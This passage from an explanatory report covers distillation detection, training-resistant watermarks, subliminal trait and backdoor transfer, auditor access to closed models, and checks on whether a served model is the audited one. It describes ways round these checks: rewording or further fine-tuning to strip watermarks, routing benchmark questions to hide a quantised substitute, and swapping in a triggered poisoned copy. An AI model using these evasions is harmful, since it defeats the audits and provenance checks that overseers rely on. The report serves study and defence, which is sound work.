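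When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method identified none of its students. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' full reasoning from customers but have it themselves, so they are better placed to run this test than an outside auditor. The result also depends on which earlier version of the student is used as the reference. For students of GPT-OSS-120B that started from a chat-trained Llama, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero when the reference was a Llama without chat training.

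Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models of unknown origin. For QwQ-32B, a Qwen model released two months after R1, they used a preview released two months before R1 as the reference, and R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top. R1 also showed signs of o1's tendency to use unusual Unicode characters. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation. The reference they chose for R1 was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model. The researchers call these results preliminary because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other.

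They describe their access as black-box, but it is grey-box in the usual sense, because the investigator needs the probabilities that the suspect model and its earlier version assign to text somebody else wrote. Anyone can compute these from open weights, but few commercial interfaces provide them.

### With the distiller's questions

A developer that has identified a distiller's accounts from its traffic knows which questions the distiller asked. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, used such questions to build a test with a p-value. They trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. The second group shows how an innocent model would score. If none of its $M$ members scores as high as the suspect, the p-value is

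$$p = \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With 50 innocent models, that is about 0.02. To get down to 0.001, the owner would have to train 999.

On single questions, the two groups were hard to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.67. When the evidence from 500 questions was added up, the test identified every distilled suspect with no false positives. A simpler score, which counts how often the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's, did just as well at this stage and needs no probabilities. But the investigator has to feed the suspect the teacher's text and ask for the next token at each position, which many chat interfaces don't allow.

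The study used one teacher and one type of student. The models that weren't distilled from the teacher were trained only on reference answers, so the study doesn't show that the test can tell this teacher's students from those of another model that reasons similarly. A rival accused of distillation would probably claim to have trained on such a model's outputs. Chen and Du also assume that the suspect model was trained in the same way as the comparison models.

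Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, offer a way to check whether a suspect trained on a particular question. They noticed that a student answers questions from its training set with unusual certainty. Their test has the student write up to 300 tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and averages

$$(1-p_i)^{0.6}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the token at position $i$, leaving out tokens with a probability of exactly 1. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.06, and if every token has a probability of 0.9, it is 0.25. A low score suggests that the student has seen the question before.

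In the main experiments, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.92, depending on the student and the dataset. In the best case, the test identified 47 per cent of the training questions at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Methods based on how well the student predicts the words of the question did little better than guessing, because the student was trained to predict the answers, not the questions.

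Zhang and colleagues designed the test to find benchmark questions that had leaked into training data, and it doesn't reveal who answered them. It would still be suspicious if the suspect model was trained on thousands of questions that one group of accounts put to Claude, unless the questions came from a public collection. A related method in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the student before and after distillation, but it requires examples of questions already known to be in the training set and complete next-token probabilities from both versions.

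### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can make its outputs easier to trace before anyone distils them. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with the EU AI Act. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark instead makes this choice using a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce.

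Suppose the watermark's key favours "grey" over "overcast" after the words "cold and". A student that trains on many of Claude's answers will learn to prefer "grey" there, even if its maker never notices the pattern. Researchers call a watermark that passes to students in this way "radioactive" (*TextSeal*, 2026). The preference is harder to learn if the key depends on more of the preceding words, because each combination of words appears less often.

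The older text-only test counts favoured tokens in the student's answers. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive one:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts on one subject.
2. Have the teacher answer a separate set of prompts with its real key, then again with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
3. For each set of answers, calculate a gradient that shows how the weights of a small, clean model would have to change to make those answers more likely.
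4. Remove the parts of the gradients that reflect the subject or ordinary writing, using answers from 43 clean models.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's.

If a suspect model never learned from the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so the owner knows the false-positive rate in advance. The test uses the small model's weights and gradients but needs only text from the suspect model.

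Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 student models for each version of the watermark, all on mathematical reasoning. The table shows the share of these models they detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | New test | Older test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

Most of the students the test missed had failed to learn much mathematics, so their owners would have lost little. Qwen3-8B-Base is an exception. Its students solved 87 per cent of school-level problems, but the three-token version of the test caught only 24 per cent of those students.

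The test has to question the student on the subject it was distilled on. Students distilled on mathematics went undetected when the researchers questioned them about code or in ordinary chat. The watermark also has to be in most of the training data. In the three-token version, detection was no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training examples carried the watermark, and exceeded 90 per cent once three quarters did (at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent). That should keep the test from flagging a developer who picked up a few of Claude's answers from the web, but it also protects a distiller who mixes the answers of several teachers. A positive result shows only that the suspect trained on the teacher's text, which its maker might have found in a public dataset.

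Nobody has published such a test on models trained on Claude's outputs. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and Chang and colleagues detected most students of a teacher with a SynthID watermark. But Anthropic says that the mark is sparser in code and factual passages, where fewer word choices fit. Distillers often want these kinds of text. On some older models, including Opus 4.6, the text may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the sampling settings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

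A distiller can weaken the watermark by training the student further on clean data. The next table gives detection rates for the three-token watermark at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The last column covers a test that feeds the student the answers it was distilled on and records which token the student ranks first at each position.

| Further training | New test, on the student's text | Test on token predictions |
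|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 93% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 95% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the watermark is no longer detectable in the text the student generates, but the student still gives extra probability to the watermark's favoured tokens when it is run on the teacher outputs it was trained on. Chang and colleagues call the second test idealised because an outside auditor doesn't have those outputs. The teacher's developer may have them if it kept the teacher's answers and can identify the distiller's accounts.

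Rewording the teacher's answers before training can also evade detection. Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Asking Back*, say this can remove a watermark carried by individual tokens while keeping the knowledge. They instead mark how the teacher interacts with users and look for the same pattern in the student. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in student to choose the tokens that should be easiest to detect after training, and report stronger detection even when they don't know the real student's architecture. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a mark that passes to students even when the teacher only scores their answers, so there is no teacher text to watermark.

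### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up things from its teacher that nobody planted and no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers give a teacher some preference, such as a favourite animal, and ask it for something unrelated, such as ten whole numbers below 100. After they train a student on the numbers, it becomes more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own.

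The original explanation is that the teacher and student started with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small vector $d$. If $g$ is the gradient of the model's output on some input, the two outputs differ by about $g \cdot d$. A training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta\,(g\cdot d)\,g$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The dot product of this change with $d$ is

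$$\eta\,(g\cdot d)^2$$

which is never negative. With $d = (1, 2)$ and $g = (3, 1)$, for instance, the outputs differ by 5, the student moves in the direction (15, 5), and the dot product is $25\eta$. Whatever the input is about, a small step never takes the student away from the teacher. If the models started with different weights, their gradients also differ and the argument no longer applies.

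Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and in August 2026 *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that transfer requires shared starting weights. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. The algebra therefore explains one way traits pass between models, but it can't be the only one.

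A distiller can't reliably remove the teacher's influence by deleting suspicious sentences, because that influence can be carried by a few tokens that mean nothing to a reader. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Backdoors can pass the same way, so a distiller's model may inherit one from a poisoned teacher even if the distiller never sees the trigger.

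The traits themselves are weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular teacher's outputs. Many unrelated models might also show a preference for owls, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found that students often pick up a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own. An investigator who has the student's weights from before and after distillation can look for traits directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, without the training data. This method shows which traits the student learned, but it doesn't identify the teacher.

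### Activations or token probabilities?

There is no good evidence yet that reading a student's activations detects distillation better than reading its token probabilities. The nearest thing to a comparison is Li and colleagues' test on nine pairs, where the similarity of hidden states gave the right answer for four and several text-only methods did better. That was a crude use of activations, so the result is only weak evidence against them. But the most successful tests of language models don't use the suspect's activations. Rawat and colleagues' test needs its token probabilities, while Chen and Du's test and the watermark test that survived fine-tuning can work with just its most likely tokens.

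The watermark results show that a test of the text alone can miss a trace that remains in the model. Chang and colleagues present this as a gap between black-box and white-box access, but the two tests also differed in what the investigator knew. In the more successful test, the investigator had the student's training examples. That test might have worked nearly as well through an interface that returned only the most likely next token, and much worse with the full weights but no training examples.

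A better detector that uses activations may well exist, since activations contain more information than the probabilities computed from them. To show that activations help, researchers would have to compare activation-based and probability-based tests on the same students at the same false-positive rate, and include models that had learned similar reasoning from another source.

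## Who can obtain access to internals, and what can replace it?

An outside auditor can't study a closed model's activations or weights unless the developer agrees. Two papers from 2024 reach different conclusions about how much auditors lose without that access.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, can never rule out failures. An auditor with white-box access has better ways to search. The auditor can use gradients to find which change to a prompt is most likely to produce a harmful answer, which a black-box tester has to estimate from many queries. The auditor can also alter activations directly, which may bring out a behaviour whose trigger is hard to find, or fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

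Part of their evidence is that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models. Researchers used the open models' gradients to find prompts that also worked on the closed ones. Gradients are therefore valuable, but an auditor without access to a model's gradients can sometimes use another model's instead.

Casper and colleagues also hope that internals can help rule out a behaviour. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. This reasoning is sound in principle, but an auditor can try only some classifiers, and in most layers of Gaperon-8B, the French-or-English probes failed to detect that the model was about to switch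 to French.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave very differently, so only the trained model shows how a particular system behaves. They liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

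They conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access. This access exposes few trade secrets, and auditors can use the same test on systems with different designs. The results also describe the behaviour users will encounter, whereas a flaw in the training data may not affect that behaviour.

Much of this is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough, and that it doesn't reveal a developer's intentions or how to fix a fault. The two papers differ on access beyond the minimum. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a large-scale procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues want white-box access and background material whenever an audit calls for high scrutiny.

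Which view is more persuasive depends on what the auditor is measuring. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires employers to check hiring software for bias. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. With 10,000 applicants from a group, the auditor can estimate that group's selection rate to within about one percentage point (at 95 per cent confidence), and access to the weights would add little. A backdoor is a worst-case problem, because a single untested prompt can make a model unsafe. Casper and colleagues' case is much stronger for backdoors, although later experiments gave it mixed support. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the team with only API access failed, but the best tools on AuditBench were black-box.

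The auditor's starting presumption also affects how much a developer discloses. Cen and Alur point out that a developer has no incentive to hand over evidence if the auditor presumes that the system complies with the rules until shown otherwise. If the auditor presumes a violation, the developer has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. But a developer could hardly do that for backdoors, since no test can certify that a model has none.

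### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators with black-box access sometimes also see the model's written reasoning, according to Charnock and colleagues, but they get little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

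METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, listed what OpenAI gave it to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) through an API, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide for its coding agent and answered a questionnaire about risk. The list doesn't include weights, activations or logits.

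OpenAI itself uses internal signals that don't appear in its evaluator's list. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that read the activations of Sol and a sister model, Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, again with access to raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies couldn't veto the public report, whereas OpenAI could have vetoed some of the conclusions about GPT-5.6. But they could redact information about themselves or withdraw from the exercise without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions.

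Some evaluators received documents that the public didn't. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. To review another Anthropic report, on automated research, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's tests of whether fine-tuning could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. Such material helps an auditor judge a developer's methods, but it doesn't let the auditor run a backdoor scanner.

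Government institutes don't have guaranteed access either. Britain's institute, AISI, says in an undated post that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic hadn't explained the decision, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release just days earlier.

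Outsiders usually need a developer's cooperation to examine a model's internals, but not when the weights are open. METR assessed DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's involvement, according to the list of past assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anyone can download R1's weights and read its activations. Judging by that list, this is more access than METR had to GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's partner.

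The EU code may not change this much. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe these correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They suggest that black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, and that white-box access might suit a model with a step change in abilities. If they are right, a developer could meet the code's lowest standard without giving an evaluator any access to the model's internals.

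### Signals that help auditors and thieves

Developers have some reason to be cautious, because information that helps an auditor can also help somebody copy the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the complete model, weights included, soon appeared on BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives this case as an example of accidental exposure. The report, written for the British defence institute RUSI with funding from Google, also matches types of access to types of theft. For example, answers, logits and raw reasoning can all help somebody distil a model.

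The conflict is clearest for raw reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic hide from customers because student models learn so much from it. Evaluators want it for other reasons, such as to see whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it declined to answer. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues class it as grey-box.

Activations can give away weights. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few weights is unlikely to matter much, but that sharing the products of weights and activations may let somebody reconstruct the weights. Suppose a neuron has two unknown weights, and its output before any further processing is

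$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

If a neuron's weighted sum is 8 for inputs (1, 2) and 9 for inputs (3, 1), its weights must be $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$. Recovering the weights of a neuron with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 such measurements, provided they are exact and independent. Each token position supplies one, so a single long document could be enough. An auditor who recorded these values throughout the model to look for a backdoor would also have most of what they needed to copy the model.

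Limiting queries helps against some kinds of copying. Activation matching takes several thousand prompts, while even the smallest of the three distillation campaigns Anthropic described collected over 150,000 exchanges. A limit of 10,000 queries would therefore allow the audit but leave a distiller with far less data than those campaigns collected. But if each query returned all the logits, 10,000 would be more than enough to work out the width of a model like Gaperon-8B.

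### Looking inside without taking the weights

The simplest compromise is for auditors to work at the developer's offices, so the weights never leave its machines. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site auditors can use any white-box method and follow up unexpected results. They can sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do. Employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them.

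Auditors can also work remotely. The developer gives them a mock model with the same structure as the real one, and they use it to write and debug their tests. They then send the code to the developer, who runs it on the real model and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this general kind of remote access "de facto white-box" because auditors can run white-box methods without being able to copy the weights.

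An interface that returns only results can still expose a model's internals. An auditor who submits a probe with one weight set to 1 and the rest to 0 reads a single activation exactly. With 4,096 such probes, they could read the entire residual stream at one position. The developer therefore has to restrict which probes auditors submit, or how many, and might use these limits to block an inconvenient test. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes, and say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem.

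Both arrangements leave the developer in control of the machine. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces that control. It is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change, and the hardware can produce a signed statement of what the enclave has loaded. An auditor could use one to test a developer's weights without seeing them or revealing the tests.

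Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much an enclave slows a model. They ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the enclave cut output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3 per cent, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. These slowdowns are small, but the test didn't cover models spread across many chips, as the largest commercial models are. Charnock and colleagues add that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

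The signed statement is useful only if the auditor knows what it should contain. The developer can therefore publish a hash of the weights, a short string calculated from them that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. The hash commits the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. A quantised copy has a different hash, so the developer needs a separate hash, and arguably a separate audit, for every version in use.

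A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave. It shows cryptographically that the weights behind the published hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The auditor then doesn't need to trust any hardware, but Cai and colleagues say producing such proofs for large language models still takes substantial extra computation.

| Arrangement | What the auditor still has to trust |
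|---|---|
| On-site access | That the developer has loaded the model it will release |
| Interface that runs the auditor's code | That the developer ran the code on the real model and returned the true results |
| Secure enclave | The chip's maker, the software inside the enclave, and the hash of the weights |
| Published hash alone | Whoever compares it with the weights in use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and that the hash belongs to the audited model |

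### Is the served model the audited one?

Even a thorough audit covers only the model the auditor examined. Customers who use a model through an API see only its answers, so the provider could serve them a different model. It might use a smaller or quantised model to save money, or switch models to manage heavy demand. Cen and Alur say that black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if auditors and customers get the same model.

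Cai and colleagues tested, mostly on open models, whether a customer could detect a substitution from the text it received. They trained classifiers to distinguish quantised copies of four models from the originals, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right 48.7 to 51.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In earlier work, a similar method had distinguished unrelated models with about 98 per cent accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80 per cent. A customer using this method therefore has a reasonable chance of noticing a completely different model, but hardly any chance of noticing a quantised copy.

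Asking the model what it is didn't help either. Models usually gave their family name correctly, but they were right about details such as their size less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction to claim to be LLaMA also often fooled the test. Benchmark scores were only slightly more informative. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8. Quantising the smaller Llama-3-8B lowered its mathematics score by about five points, but a provider could hide that drop by recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the original model.

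A more sensitive test uses maximum mean discrepancy, the score that Liu and colleagues used to find distillers' queries. The test compares the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy, counting the positions where two answers have the same token to measure their similarity. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better on larger models until the provider mixed real and substitute answers. When 20 per cent of the answers came from the substitute, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

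As with diluted distillation queries, the score falls with the square of the share, so a 20 per cent share leaves only 4 per cent of the signal. Many more samples would recover it, but would also make the test more sensitive to harmless differences. Across 100 prompts, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between their own copy of a model and commercial providers' copies, even when every copy always chose the most likely token.

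Log-probabilities gave the strongest signal of any software method, because even a slight change to the weights changes them. Cai and colleagues still judge the method not accurate enough, since different chips and software also change them. The method requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for a closed one, and a provider that returns log-probabilities. In March 2025, seven of the eleven providers Cai and colleagues surveyed returned some, and the other four, including Anthropic, returned none. Activation hashes also require the checker to run the same weights.

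Newer tests are designed to work without access to the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that builds a fingerprint of each model from a reference endpoint (a service assumed to run the advertised model) and compares a reseller's answers with it. The study covers 16 models from 10 families, including closed ones such as Claude and GPT. A customer could use such a test to check a reseller against the developer's own service, but the test can't show that the developer's service runs the model that an auditor examined.

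A substituted model is even harder to detect if it has been poisoned. A developer, or an intruder on its servers, could replace an audited model with a copy that behaves differently only when a trigger appears. Tests that compare answers to ordinary prompts would then find no difference, however many samples the customer collected. To rule this out, the auditor would have to record a hash of the weights it examined, and the provider would have to use an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to show that it was serving those weights. METR doesn't mention any such check in its account of its GPT-5.6 evaluation.
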